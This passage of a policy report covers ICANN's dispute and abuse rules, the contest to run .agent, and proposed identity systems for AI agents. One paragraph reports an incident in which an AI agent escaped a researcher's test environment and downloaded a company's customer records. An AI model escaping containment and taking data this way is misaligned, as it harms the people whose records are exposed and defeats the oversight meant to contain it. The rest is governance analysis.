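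Geist's figures could not distinguish biased panellists from weak defences, because the UDRP does not assign similar contested cases to providers at random. But the incentive Geist described does not depend on those figures. Daniel Klerman, a law professor at the University of Southern California, returned to it in *Forum Selling and Domain-Name Disputes* (2016), which treats the UDRP as an example of tribunals competing for the people who choose them. ICANN has not adopted the obvious remedy, which is to take the choice of provider away from the complainant.

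Complainants now win well over nine in ten decided cases. Panels can also find reverse domain name hijacking, which means that a complainant brought a case in bad faith to take a name from its rightful owner. Isenberg (2025), in *Domain Dispute Digest*, counted such findings in only 1.3 per cent of decisions in the second quarter of 2025. Both figures may mean that weak or abusive complaints are rare, or that panellists are reluctant to rule against the side that selects their provider. In either case, the UDRP does little to deter abusive complaints, because it imposes no penalty on complainants found to have brought them.

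Despite these doubts, the UDRP is the nearest precedent for large-scale private adjudication. It works partly because its panels decide a narrow question. In a 2025 case brought by an American influencer, which WIPO lists among the year's notable decisions, the panel had to separate cybersquatting from ordinary trademark infringement, a broader subject that courts handle. The name also stays in use while the panel decides, and a court can still reverse a transfer. By contrast, a registrar that suspends a name for abuse takes it out of use before any independent panel has looked at the case.

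### The 2024 rules on DNS abuse

The old duty to "respond appropriately" to reports of abuse had an obvious gap, because a registrar could investigate a phishing site, reply politely and leave it running. Registries and registrars agreed to stricter terms, which took effect on 5 April 2024. They cover five harms:

- phishing, which tricks people into giving up passwords or money;
- malware, meaning software that damages or takes over a computer;
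- botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers;
- pharming, which diverts people from a real website to a fake one;
- spam, but only when someone uses it to deliver one of the other four.

A registrar that has actionable evidence of DNS abuse, such as phishing, must promptly take the steps reasonably necessary to stop or disrupt it, but it does not always have to suspend the domain name. If criminals hack a bakery's website and add a phishing page, suspension would also cut off the bakery's orders and email, so warning the bakery or its web host may be a better first step. A registry that learns of abuse must either refer it to the registrar or act itself.

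The list leaves out counterfeit goods, defamation, hate speech and most ordinary scams. It roughly follows the distinction that non-commercial groups made in 2017, in a statement EFF helped to write. They accepted action against domain names that supported phishing or controlled botnets, but wanted disputes over the legality of a web page to be handled elsewhere. The distinction is imprecise, since a phishing page is also content, and someone has to look at it to see that it imitates a bank. Phishing is distinctive because people in nearly every country agree it is fraud and the evidence is usually easy to check.

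ICANN reported that in the first six months it opened 192 investigations, which led to the suspension of more than 2,700 domain names and the disabling of more than 350 phishing sites. In July 2024 it also sent a formal breach notice to the registry for .top, a domain popular with phishers. These totals are small compared with the total amount of phishing, but they exclude names that registrars suspend without prompting from ICANN. They also do not show whether phishing fell or how many suspensions were mistakes.

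ICANN's policy work in 2026 deals with two gaps in these rules, one of which concerns related domains. Criminals often register names in batches, so a new rule might require a registrar that finds phishing on one name to check the customer's others. This would catch some attacks before they start. It could also harm innocent people if registrars suspended names merely for sharing an account with a bad one. A web designer, for example, may hold names for dozens of clients in one account.

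The other gap is that the abuse rules provide no appeal comparable to a UDRP panel. The owner of a suspended name can complain to the registrar or go to court, but an IRP reviews only ICANN's conduct. Like the operator of the blocked travel agents, the owner needs a quick independent review after the suspension.

At a meeting with ICANN's board in March 2026, a representative of commercial users complained that abuse "occurs in hours or days, but ICANN policy develops in years" (ICANN, 2026). The speaker did not expect one group's work on DNS abuse to leave the policy council until late 2027, and feared that AI would make the delay more harmful. The slow process gives registrars and civil society time to object to bad rules, but meanwhile registrars decide for themselves how to handle related names and complaints about suspensions.

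### Why ICANN would not disconnect Russia

In the days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to punish Russia by revoking .ru, .рф and .su (Digital Watch, *Ukraine asks ICANN to cut Russia off from the domain space*). He also asked it to help revoke the security certificates of websites in those domains and to shut down root servers in Russia. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused on 2 March 2022.

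ICANN could not do some of what Ukraine asked. Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off from the domain space* summarises Marby's explanation that other companies issue the certificates and independent operators run the root servers. ICANN's subsidiary does process changes to the root zone, but Marby objected that ICANN had no authority to order the removal of .ru. For country domains, ICANN mainly checks requests from authorised parties in the country concerned, and its policies do not let it disconnect a domain at another country's request.

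In his letter, quoted in Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine's Big Ask*, Marby also warned of "devastating and permanent effects" on trust in the system. A government that had seen ICANN remove one country's domain would have reason to build its own root zone. Marby added that people needed open access to the internet to find reliable information and different points of view, which was also true of Russians who opposed the war.

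CircleID's *ICANN, Ukraine and Leveraging Internet Identifiers* (2022) defends the refusal on grounds of due process and asks who would have made the decision. ICANN had no procedure for weighing evidence about a war and no way to hear the millions of people who used .ru names. If it had acted on this invasion, it would have had no obvious reason not to act on others. The Internet Society and RIPE NCC, which hands out internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, also supported the refusal.

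Others thought the internet's technical bodies should not rule out sanctions entirely. In a letter published on 10 March and reported by Domain Incite, 36 technology policy veterans, including current and former ICANN directors, proposed a list of sanctioned names and addresses that networks could block, much as they already block spam. The list could include military and propaganda sites but leave out hospitals and newspapers. This would be less blunt than removing a whole country, but somebody would still have to choose the sites and hear appeals. ICANN's refusal is easier to defend than its general claim to neutrality, because American sanctions can still affect which registries and registrars it may contract with.

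### When privacy law caught up with the ownership register

ICANN was less cautious about publishing personal data. For years its contracts made registrars publish the name, postal and email addresses, and phone number of nearly every owner of a generic domain name in WHOIS, a public register that anyone could search for free. Police, security researchers and trademark lawyers relied on the register, but spammers and stalkers could use it too.

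European privacy regulators had been warning since 2003 that this conflicted with European law. ICANN had a procedure for registrars caught between its contract and their national law, but they usually couldn't use it until the authorities were taking action against them. The warnings had little effect while the penalties for breaking privacy law were small, because losing ICANN's accreditation would ruin a registrar.

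The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation reversed those risks. From 25 May 2018, regulators could fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. On 17 May, ICANN's board adopted an emergency rule that let registrars hide most personal details from the public while continuing to collect them.

On the day the law took effect, ICANN sued EPAG, a German registrar that planned to stop collecting separate administrative and technical contacts for each domain name. Within days, a court in Bonn refused to order EPAG to continue, because ICANN had not shown that it needed the extra data. The permanent policy took full effect only in August 2025, more than seven years after the emergency rule.

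Owners gained privacy, but investigators lost a tool they had used for two decades, with almost no time to prepare. They now have to ask the registrar for hidden details. Since November 2023 ICANN has run a service that forwards these requests, but it cannot force a registrar to grant one. A 2022 European Union cybersecurity directive moves partly in the other direction by requiring registries and registrars to verify owners' details and answer legitimate requests for them within 72 hours.

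A statute therefore changed the rule within weeks, after fifteen years of objections inside ICANN had failed to do so. The delay made the change more disruptive because so many people had come to depend on the old rule. If ICANN had taken the regulators' warnings seriously in 2003, it could have built a system of controlled access gradually instead of improvising one under threat of fines.

### Promises about content in registry contracts

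A registry might voluntarily restrict content. The operator of a domain for children's websites, for example, could promise to keep out gambling, and parents might trust the promise more if ICANN could enforce it. In the 2012 application round, ICANN began adding such promises, called "public interest commitments", to registry contracts. Bricteux (2016), in *Regulating Online Content through the Internet Architecture*, objected that ICANN had added them at governments' request after the round had started, without using its normal policy process. If ICANN enforced them, private companies could end up policing content with no safeguard for website owners' freedom of expression.

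The dispute returned when ICANN planned its next round. Its intellectual property and business groups argued that the bylaws already allowed it to enforce promises about content. Domain Incite's *ICANN content policing power grab may be dead* reports that the intellectual property group distinguished between ICANN imposing restrictions and a registry "voluntarily proposing and submitting to" them. The committee for individual users also wanted ICANN to allow such promises, but thought this required a change to the bylaws.

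According to *Jury still out on ICANN’s content policing powers*, ICANN's board agreed at first that it would need to amend the bylaws, and it was worried about "political, practical, and reputational risks". Its caution was sensible. Once a promise is in the contract, ICANN has to decide whether a particular website breaks it, which Grogan had said it could not do. A promise also may not be very voluntary if a registry makes it to overcome a government's objection to its application. The bakery's owner, who would lose the name, would have had no part in the agreement.

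In June 2024 ICANN's board decided not to amend the bylaws and not to accept commitments in next-round contracts that restrict content. The 2026 Applicant Guidebook, which governs the round that opened on 30 April 2026, follows this decision. An applicant may still propose voluntary commitments, for instance about who can register a name, but ICANN must approve each one and will not accept a restriction on content.

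The decision limits ICANN more than it limits registries, because a registry can still put content rules in its own terms and suspend customers who break them. The decision keeps ICANN from becoming a censor, but customers who lose a name under a registry's rules don't get the protections of ICANN's process, and a registry can later drop a popular promise without breaching its contract with ICANN. Conduct rules like those proposed for .agent would raise the same problem if they restricted what agents do or publish after they get a name.

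### What ICANN has said about AI

ICANN has given no sign that it wants to police the conduct of AI systems. Its newsletter of 26 March 2026 introduced a post by its head of research, Matt Larson, called "Artificial Intelligence and the Work of ICANN" (ICANN, 2026). The post, dated 24 March, mainly discusses large language models such as ChatGPT. According to Define Gravity's *Governance at Scale vs Truth at Scale*, Larson argued that AI does not change ICANN's core mission or the basic design of the DNS. Larson did expect more DNS traffic from machines and more large-scale abuse, and noted that people could use AI to flood ICANN's policy discussions with comments.

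A staff post does not bind the board, but the bylaws support the same position. ICANN's mission is one of the fundamental bylaws, which the board cannot change alone. ICANN could more easily take on a clerical role. Its mission already includes keeping registries of technical identifiers when the internet's standards bodies ask for them, and such a body could ask it to keep one for agents. Keeping that registry would not give ICANN authority over how the agents behave.

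## The contest to run .agent

ICANN will soon choose who runs .agent, a top-level domain named after AI agents, though it shows no wish to police the agents themselves. The winner will decide who can register a .agent name and on what terms, and could suspend the names of operators who break its rules. Thirteen organisations applied, including OpenAI, Meta and Google. Another applicant, the Agent Community, wants every .agent name to have a person or organisation accountable for the agents behind it.

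### Who applied

On 7 October 2026, ICANN published 1,615 applications from 481 applicants in its first round of new top-level domains since 2012. More applicants wanted .agent than any other name. CircleID's *OpenAI, Meta and Registry Operators Seek New gTLDs* and CaptainDNS's *New gTLD 2026* (2026) both give a figure of 13 applicants, based on ICANN's list of contention sets, which are groups of applications that cannot all succeed because they seek the same name or confusingly similar ones. Some news reports gave a lower figure, including *谷歌、Meta 等公司竞逐申请 .agent 域名* (杨, 2026), for the Chinese site DoNews, which counted ten. Thirteen is the safer number because it comes from ICANN's own list.

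That list shows the position on 7 October. Applicants then had two weeks to switch to a replacement name they had submitted in advance, and 152 did. According to CircleID's *ICANN Confirms 1,610 New gTLD Applications as Contention Falls Ahead of Evaluation* (2026), applicants had also withdrawn nine applications by 17 November. It is unclear whether any of these changes involved .agent.

CircleID's *From Apps to Agents* identifies nine of the thirteen, seven of which appear in the table. The other two are Open Agent Registry (the company behind the Agent Community's bid) and an entity that gives Alibaba Cloud's website as its own. The total for Identity Digital comes from *Identity Digital bids for 216 new internet suffixes* (Sugue, 2026). The other totals come from ICANN's public database *Applications*, and most of them are CircleID's counts.

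| Applicant for .agent | Applications in the round | Some other names it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Identity Digital, through a subsidiary | 216 | .portal, .coin, .identity |
| XYZ.COM | 139 | .api, .automation, .brand |
| Intercap Registry | 71 | .account |
| Radix | 46 | .agi, .asi |
| Google, through Charleston Road Registry | 39 | .gemini, .intelligence, .mcp |
| Meta | 18 | .llama, .superintelligence |
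| OpenAI | 15 | .chatgpt, .agi, .mcp |

The first four make money by selling domain names, so they have a reason to keep requirements for buyers light. Identity Digital already runs .info and raised its price every year after ICANN removed the price cap. Google, Meta and OpenAI build agents and might gain more from connecting .agent to their own products. Anthropic, another large AI developer, applied only for .anthropic and .claude.

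ICANN's *Module 3 Application Submission* bars a company from running a generic word as a top-level domain for its own exclusive use, so if OpenAI won .agent, it would have to let outsiders register names. The standard contract would also require it to give all registrars equal access. But that contract has no price caps, and because it normally renews every ten years, the winner could expect to keep .agent for a long time. OpenAI could also end up judging complaints about its competitors' agents.

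A different .agent already exists outside the DNS. Unstoppable Domains, a company that sells names recorded on blockchains, launched it in December 2025 (IP Twins, 2025). Like names in a rival root list, its names work only for people who have set their software to use them. If ICANN adds .agent to the root zone, the same name could have two owners.

### How ICANN will choose

ICANN has started by checking the names themselves for problems such as confusing similarity and clashes with names already in use elsewhere. Anyone can comment on an application, and evaluators will consider comments submitted before 16 March 2027. People and organisations with standing have until the same date to file formal objections, which outside dispute providers decide. They can object that a name is confusingly similar to another, infringes legal rights, conflicts with a limited set of public interests, or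 faces opposition from the community it refers to. The loser can appeal, according to ICANN's *Glossary*.

Governments can issue early warnings during the same period. A warning is only a notice, according to ICANN's *Does a GAC Member Early Warning stop an application from proceeding?* The applicant can talk to the government, change its application, continue without changes or withdraw. Formal advice from the whole GAC is more serious. It stopped DotConnectAfrica's bid for .africa until a panel intervened. As of early December 2026, no government warning or formal objection about .agent appeared to be public.

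If several applicants for .agent remain after these stages, ICANN has two ways to choose between them. A community applicant can ask for Community Priority Evaluation, in which an independent panel scores its application. If it passes, it beats all the ordinary applicants, however much they would have paid. If nobody passes, or if more than one community applicant does, ICANN holds an auction. The consulting firm Analysys Mason will do the scoring, according to Agent Community's *One piece of the trusted-agent puzzle*, which gives the maximum points as follows:

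- 6 for community establishment, meaning whether a real and organised community exists;
- 4 for nexus, meaning how closely the name matches that community;
- 2 for registration policies;
- 4 for endorsement by the community.

The pass mark is 12 out of 16. An applicant could pass with no points for endorsement if it got full marks elsewhere, but it would fail if it got only one of the six points for having a community.

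That may be the Agent Community's weak point. The group began in January 2025, sixteen months before applications opened, and now has nearly 30,000 members. But anyone who develops, researches, deploys or operates agents can join for free in about a minute, according to Agent Community's *Join the community building the agentic web*. The group's events, newsletter and technical work are better evidence of a community than the number of sign-ups. The name could also cause trouble, because estate, travel and insurance agents used the word long before AI developers did.

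Scoring a community application requires judgement, and losing applicants may challenge the result. Dot Registry's successful IRP over .inc, .llc and .llp arose from a community evaluation. An auction is simpler and harder to dispute, but it selects whoever will pay most, which has little to do with who would treat agents' operators fairly.

The Agent Community would probably lose an auction. *What ICANN's Contention Sets Reveal About New gTLD Values* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that .app also attracted 13 applicants in the 2012 round, and that Google bought it for $25 million. The price of .shop reached $41.5 million with only seven bidders, so the number of applicants is a poor guide to the price of .agent. ICANN offers an auction credit to applicants that qualify for financial support, but caps it at $1.75 million, 7 per cent of what Google paid for .app.

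ICANN's *Module 5 Contention Set Resolution* bans applicants from settling the contest privately, as many did after 2012. They may not pay each other to withdraw, hold a private auction or form a joint venture. From 7 October, applicants for the same name may not discuss their applications or strategy with each other, and the ban extends to public statements. It lasts until an applicant withdraws or the winner signs a contract. ICANN can disqualify offenders, keep their fees and impose financial penalties. The main restrictions cover dealings between rival applicants, so ICANN would need other rules to catch a backer like Verisign, which secretly financed the winning bid for .web but had not applied for the name itself.

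The ban makes it harder for companies to buy off their competitors, but it also means that OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Agent Community can no longer agree to run .agent together through a neutral foundation, which might have suited the domain. They can talk to each other to settle a formal objection, but they may not exchange money or anything else of value.

ICANN waits until after the contest to fully check whether the winner has the money and technical ability to run a domain. The base fee is $227,000 per application, and evaluation typically takes 14 to 20 months, or longer for a contested name, according to Agent Community's *CPE, auctions, and the 2026 gTLD round*. ICANN has not set a date for resolving contested names.

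### What the Agent Community proposes

Balázs Nemethi, who directed the Decentralized Identity Foundation from 2020 to 2023, founded the project, which supporters also call the Agent Community Foundation. He submitted the application on 12 August 2026, forty minutes before the deadline. The central proposal of *We Filed the .agent Application. Here Is What It Took* (Nemethi, 2026) is that anyone who registers a .agent name must be identifiable and accept responsibility for the agents that operate under it.

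Someone dealing with one of these agents could check that a real person or organisation had accepted responsibility for it, but the operator's identity could stay private until there was a genuine need to reveal it. This would protect developers who have reason to avoid publicity, and it would not repeat ICANN's mistake of publishing every domain owner's address. However, a traveller whose money has disappeared would need the operator's name quickly, so it matters a lot who decides when the need is genuine. The Agent Community does not plan to do all the verification itself. Outside providers could do it, or operators could use credentials they already have, so it would be important to hold every verifier to the same standard.

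Nemethi has proposed these commitments as contract terms in Specifications 11 and 12 of the registry contract. ICANN could act against the registry for breaking them, which makes them stronger than promises on a website. ICANN must evaluate a community applicant's registration policies before the application can enter the priority evaluation, and the applicant can ask to amend them, for instance in response to an objection. The final rules may therefore differ from those filed in August. ICANN refuses to enforce restrictions on content, so it could hold the registry to a rule about who may register but not about what agents may publish.

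The Agent Community says the people who build on .agent should govern it. Verified members would have an equal say whatever their size, so a two-person project would count as much as a laboratory with a thousand staff. Buying a domain name would not give anyone more say. Equal standing would keep large companies from dominating, but it could encourage people to create many small projects to gain influence, unless verification was strict enough to stop them.

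Agent Community names Open Agent Registry, Inc. as its operator and acknowledges that critics can object that the applicant is a company too. It answers that the important question is "whether anyone can take the keys away". That is a good test, and the applicant would pass it only if members had a legal right to enforce the charter against the company's directors and owners. ICANN's early members had no such right, which is why its board could abolish their elections.

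The application's endorsers include Hugging Face, which hosts AI models; Replit, a coding platform; Brave, a browser company; and Grab, a transport and delivery company. Nemethi says their letters set a standard for the registry to meet. Esther Dyson (2026), ICANN's first chair, also listed Alibaba Cloud as a supporter in *Know your .agent!* in May, but the October disclosure listed a competing applicant for .agent with Alibaba Cloud's website. An endorsement evidently commits a company to little if the company can also bid for .agent itself.

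### Dyson's case for a registry that regulates

Dyson chaired ICANN from 1998 to 2000 and now advises the Agent Community, an interest Dyson discloses at the start of the essay. Dyson argues that software is hard to punish because a court cannot usefully jail an AI agent and an operator can copy or alter one at will. Dyson thinks the best way to make agents accountable is to tie each one to a person or organisation that has something to lose.

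Dyson does not think ICANN can do this itself, because it is "pretty laissez-faire" and leaves each registry to decide who may register and what they may do. Anyone can buy a .org name, for example, although many people assume that the domain is for nonprofits. (Dyson wrongly says that ICANN itself tried to sell .org's registry.) A registry is therefore free to set strict rules. Dyson compares such a registry to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose information and undergo audits. Operators would go through "Know Your Agent" checks, modelled on the checks banks make on their customers.

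Dyson's main addition is compulsory liability insurance for everyone who registers an agent. An insurer that may have to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to investigate the operator, charge more for risky designs and turn away the worst. Insurance would also give victims somebody to claim from. Dyson accepts that this would make names more expensive but considers the added friction worthwhile. The requirement is Dyson's own recommendation and would bind operators only if the registry's approved policies included it.

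Insurance would probably work best for honest mistakes, such as an agent that books the wrong dates for hundreds of customers. Liability policies commonly exclude fraud by the policyholder, the case that worries most people. Insurers also have little history to use in pricing the risks of agents, so early premiums might be high. A two-person project might then have equal standing in the community but be unable to afford a name. An insurer that refused cover would also in effect be deciding who could use .agent, and it would not have to hear an appeal.

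The Agent Community and Dyson both cite .edu as a model. The comparison is useful but makes .agent look stronger than it is, because .edu relies on accrediting bodies that already decide what counts as a college, and AI agents have no equally established accreditors. The Agent Community would have to help create the standard as well as enforce it. It also accepts that knowing who operates an agent does not prove that the agent is safe.

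### Why strict rules may not bind the worst operators

Nobody has to use a .agent name. An operator that dislikes the checks can put the same agent on a .com or .ai name, or have it work through other companies' software without a public name, and a fraudster would have strong reason to do so. Strict rules for .agent would therefore bind mainly operators willing to follow them.

Dyson could reply that the domain is meant to distinguish honest operators. If customers learn to look for .agent names, an agent without one will seem less trustworthy, much as a website that claims to be an American university looks suspicious without .edu. This could help individuals and small businesses, the customers Dyson has in mind. Dyson expects large companies to rely on their own contracts and security checks.

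Software has less need of a recognisable ending, because it can check a signed credential attached to any domain. Agent Community (2026) says that any domain holder could meet its standard for a verified agent. The group has also written AID, a specification for finding an agent from an ordinary domain name, and submitted it to the IETF, the open body that writes most internet protocols. Other identity systems, such as ANS and DNSid, do not depend on .agent either. The domain is therefore less important to safety, but the registry's power is also easier to accept, since operators can get the main benefit elsewhere.

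That would change if airlines, banks or the companies that screen their traffic started to refuse agents without a .agent name. The rules would then reach many more bad operators, but honest ones could no longer leave. Agent Community's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that a corporation controlling .agent could make every agent builder a tenant on its platform. A community registry would have the same power, so agent operators would need equally strong rights of appeal under either.

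### What happens when a .agent name is suspended

Suppose Open Agent Registry wins, and a small company registers roomfinder.agent for an agent that books hotels. A traveller says the agent took a €400 deposit for a room in Lisbon that the hotel never offered. The traveller could complain to the registrar that sold the name or to the registry.

Their obligations depend on the kind of fraud. If the company used the name for a copy of the hotel's website to steal card numbers, that is phishing, and ICANN's 2024 abuse rules apply. But if the agent simply took a deposit and delivered nothing, the case would fall outside ICANN's definition of DNS abuse, so ICANN's rules would not require a suspension. The registry would have to decide under its own policies, which are still proposals.

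The company's agreement with its registrar would bind it to those policies. The registry would have to follow its own contract with ICANN, which ICANN (2025) describes as the agreement for successful applicants in this round. Suspending the domain would take down the company's website and email but would not switch off the agent. The company could move the agent to another domain the same day, and hotels that identified it by an account or password might not notice.

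| Step | Who decides | Source of the power | Likely speed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to phishing | Registrar or registry | ICANN's abuse rules | "Promptly", with no set number of hours | In force for generic domains; would apply to .agent |
| Respond to other fraud | Registry | Agent Community's policies | Depends on the final policies | Proposal |
| Reveal who runs the agent | Registry or verifier | The same policies | Depends on the final policies | Proposal |
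| Suspend the name | Registrar or registry | Registrar's customer agreement and the registry's policies | Minutes after a decision | Registrars can do this now; the registry's extra grounds are proposals |
| Appeal within the registry | Whoever the policies appoint | Agent Community's policies | Depends on the final policies | Would exist only if the approved policies provided for it |
| Complain that the registry broke its commitments | ICANN | Registry contract | The registry has 30 days to fix a breach | Would exist once ICANN signed the contract |
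| Sue | A court | Contract and national law | Days for an urgent order, often months or years for a judgment | Available now |

The UDRP would not help the company because it covers trademark disputes, and an IRP would not help because it reviews ICANN's own conduct. ICANN could press the registry to comply if it found a breach of contract, but a finding after thirty days would not recover a month of lost bookings.

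That leaves an appeal to the registry as the most practical remedy. It would need the same safeguards as an appeal for blocked travel agents, especially an independent reviewer who could restore the name within hours. Independence would matter even more if OpenAI, Meta or Google won, because the registry's owner might compete with roomfinder.agent. Anyone can use ICANN's comment forum to ask for such an appeal process before 16 March 2027, while the applicants can still request changes to their proposals.

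## Competing systems for identifying AI agents

On 30 October 2026, an AI agent downloaded a large batch of customer records from WorkOS, which makes login software for other businesses. The agent had escaped from a security researcher's test environment. WorkOS could not tell who was responsible for the agent until the researcher came forward after the company's first public notice, according to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026).

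A strict registry for .agent is one way to close this gap. Three other proposals would give agents checkable identities without that domain. The Agent Name Service (ANS) and DNSid use ordinary domain names, and the third uses security chips. None of these alone would have helped WorkOS. Nobody meant the test agent to leave the lab, so nobody had a reason to give it credentials, and a thief's agent would operate without them. Identities help against such agents only if services reject any agent without one.

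### How the Agent Name Service works

In May 2025, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) proposed a directory of agents with a registration authority in charge. The authority would check the legal entity behind each agent, enforce the registry's policies and revoke registrations. GoDaddy, a large domain registrar, began working on ANS that October, according to TechRadar's *Feeling swamped by all the different AI agent names?*

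In *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, published in April, Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) give the authority a smaller role, which they compare to a notary's. Suppose a company owns example.com and wants to register an agent that books hotel rooms.

1. The company picks a name such as ans://v1.0.0.rooms.example.com, which joins a version number to a domain it controls. Whenever it changes the agent's software, it must register a new version.
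2. It sends the registration authority the name, at least one address where others can reach the agent, and a request for an identity certificate. The authority checks that the company controls the domain by asking it to publish a code there.
3. The authority issues the identity certificate, which covers this version of the agent, alongside an ordinary web certificate for the domain. It then enters the registration in a public log designed so that nobody can alter or delete an entry unnoticed. The company adds records to its part of the DNS that point to the log.
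4. A hotel's software that wants to reach the agent looks up those records, which give the agent's address and the format it uses. Other companies can build searchable directories from the log.
5. When the agent calls the hotel, it presents its identity certificate and proves that it holds the matching secret key. In other transactions, such as paying an unfamiliar agent, software can also compare a certificate with a fingerprint stored in the DNS and with the log.

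The authority should normally complete its part in under two minutes. The result shows who controls the domain and which version of the software the company declared, but not whether the agent is running that software or behaves well. Courtney and colleagues leave the assessment of behaviour to outside auditors and to companies that would score agents on their record.

The ANS proposal's own example shows a weakness in the system. A company tells its payment agent to wire $50,000 to a supplier, but a fraudster has registered a similar domain and obtained a valid web certificate for it. The certificate proves only control of a domain, so the payment agent cannot tell the fraudster from the supplier. Basic ANS registration proves little more, so the fraudster could register the lookalike there too. Stronger protections, such as a certificate that names a verified organisation or an international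 company identifier, are optional. Using them raises an agent's score, so much of the protection against this fraud depends on who calculates the scores and how much weight others give them.

The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, adopted ANS on 10 November. A technical steering committee now governs the specification, which has grown to seven documents. The project's eleven supporters include Cisco, Salesforce, the certificate issuer DigiCert, and Cloudflare, which screens traffic for many websites (CircleID, *Every Agent Needs a Name*). The committee also handles disputes that project members cannot settle at lower levels. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes this as part of running the project and does not offer companies that lose a registration a way to appeal to the committee.

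Moving the specification to a foundation reduces GoDaddy's control over the rules, but GoDaddy still runs its own ANS registry and decides on registrations there.

ANS is also immature. CircleID reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reviewed it in June 2026 and found that the sample software used mock cryptography for demonstration. Such software cannot show whether the design would withstand an attack. The project now offers software that runs the whole registration process, but still labels its specifications as drafts.

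### DNSid

DNSid does much less than ANS. It concentrates on who is responsible for an agent, whereas ANS also covers how to find the agent and what it does. Identity Digital, the registry company that is also bidding for .agent, developed DNSid and in September 2026 turned the work into a separate company called Known. An agent's owner publishes one signed text record in the DNS, under a label reserved for the purpose. Anyone who encounters the agent can look up the record and check the signature.

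That narrower aim has advantages. On this description, an owner with a domain needs no approval from a registration authority, and a company can add the record without changing how its agents communicate. But a signature proves only that the holder of a key made the record. If the domain's owner has hidden their details, a victim might still have to ask the registrar who owns it. Known has recruited well-known advisers, including Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols. It has since appointed four more to broaden adoption, according to CircleID's *Known Expands Advisory Council to Advance DNS-Based AI Agent Identity*.

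### A registry built on security chips

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) rejects domain names as identifiers for agents because people lease them, sell them and let them lapse. If an agent's reputation were tied to its domain, a buyer could acquire the reputation along with the name. The paper proposes permanent identifiers instead, each made of 20 random consonants so that none is worth collecting.

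The structure copies the domain name system. A governance authority would set policy and accredit registrars, as ICANN does. One registry operator would keep the master database, and competing registrars would enrol agents. To enrol an agent at the highest level, its operator uses the security chip found in most modern computers. The registrar checks the manufacturer's certificate for the chip, sends a challenge that only that chip can answer, and derives a fingerprint from the chip's key. The registry then makes sure no other identity uses that fingerprint. Afterwards, a website can look up the agent's record and check a credential the registrar has issued.

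Each chip can only ever support one identity, which makes it harder for one person to create identities in bulk. ANS does little to prevent this, because one person can create thousands of names under a single domain at almost no cost. Under Drake's system, a thousand identities at the highest level would require a thousand chips or physical security tokens. Operators could also enrol with a software key, but only at a lower level where the number of identities is not limited in this way.

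The design needs a single registry because a chip could otherwise obtain a second identity from a rival registry. The registry operator would then be as hard to avoid as the root zone. Drake's safeguard is to store copies of the data elsewhere so that the governance authority can replace the operator. Until that authority exists, an interim operator is supposed to admit registrars on published criteria and promise to hand over the registry later. ICANN's early history suggests that such a promise needs a deadline and someone able to enforce it.

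### What the IETF has decided

All three systems have been submitted to the IETF as Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit and that expire after six months. *GoDaddy Pledges to Submit ANS Service to Linux Foundation* describes ANS as advancing "under the auspices" of the IETF, which suggests more IETF backing than an Internet-Draft carries. The April ANS draft was an independent submission and expired on 15 October. Drake's draft is an individual proposal with no formal standing.

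The IETF met in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November, its last meeting before the DNSid draft expires. It is unclear whether any working group took up one of the three proposals. The meeting alone could not have made one a standard, because working groups confirm their decisions on mailing lists and a finished document then needs further review. Companies may settle on a system before the IETF approves a standard, as they did with TCP/IP while governments were backing OSI.

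### Who can refuse or take away an identity

| System | Who can refuse an identity | Who can take it away | Notice and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANS, April 2026 draft | The registration authority, if an applicant fails its technical checks | The authority, if control of the domain changes or the domain keeps failing checks; the operator, when it retires the agent | No procedure for either; a later paper is to cover disputes |
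| DNSid | No separate authority, on CircleID's description; the owner needs a domain | The owner, by deleting the record; a registrar or registry, by suspending the domain | Depends mainly on the registrar or registry |
| Drake's registry | A registrar, if the evidence fails or the chip already has an identity | Nobody can revoke the permanent identifier | Drake leaves disputes over readable names to a separate governance document |

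The grounds for revocation in ANS are narrow and mostly factual. Independent monitors can report that an agent's public records no longer match the log, but they cannot revoke the agent themselves. The authority must wait for reports from more than one monitor and then check the evidence again. If it confirms the mismatch, it first suppresses the agent, so directories that follow the log stop listing it. Unlike revocation, suppression can be reversed.

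An honest operator could still lose its registration. Suppose a thief takes over example.com and registers a new version of the room-booking agent under another account. The draft requires the authority to revoke the old registration because control of the domain has changed. It does not require the authority to warn the original company first or hear its side, although the revocation would appear in the public log. Once the company recovered its domain, it could register a new version within minutes, so a mistake would be much easier to correct than one over .web. The revocation would still stay in the log permanently.

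The draft also does not settle whether an authority may turn away an applicant who passes every check. Courtney and colleagues expect several authorities to compete eventually, so a rejected company could try another. They leave name allocation, fees and dispute arbitration to a future paper on governance. The Linux Foundation's summary of the seven newer documents lists naming, registration, publication, auditing, monitoring and authentication, but not appeals.

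In slides promoting ANS, GoDaddy (2026) describes it as "subject to existing governance" by ICANN, the IETF and the forum where browser makers and certificate issuers agree their rules. This is true of the domain and the ordinary web certificate. But the identity certificate comes from a private issuer under that issuer's own policy, because the forum's rules do not allow public issuers to put ANS names in their web certificates. An IRP also could not help a company that lost its identity certificate.

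Drake goes to the other extreme and lets nobody erase an identity. A government or a hostile competitor could not have an agent removed, and a fraudster could not escape a bad record by asking for a new number on the same chip. Others would have to respond to the fraud by refusing to deal with that identity. Power would therefore move to the websites and reputation services that decide whom to refuse, and the registry's guarantees would not protect an operator from their decisions.

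Drake's rule on readable names is more appealing. An agent may have a name such as "crusty" as well as its permanent identifier. If somebody wins a dispute over the name, the registry permanently retires it instead of transferring it. A UDRP complainant can win a valuable domain, which gives companies a reason to bring weak complaints. Drake's rule removes the prospect of gaining the name, although a complainant could still use a dispute to get a rival's name retired.

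An agent can also lose standing through no fault of its operator. If the governance authority finds a chip manufacturer's certificates unsafe, the affected agents keep their identities but can no longer claim the higher level of assurance. An operator with a second device from another manufacturer could switch to it, but an operator with only one computer might have to wait.

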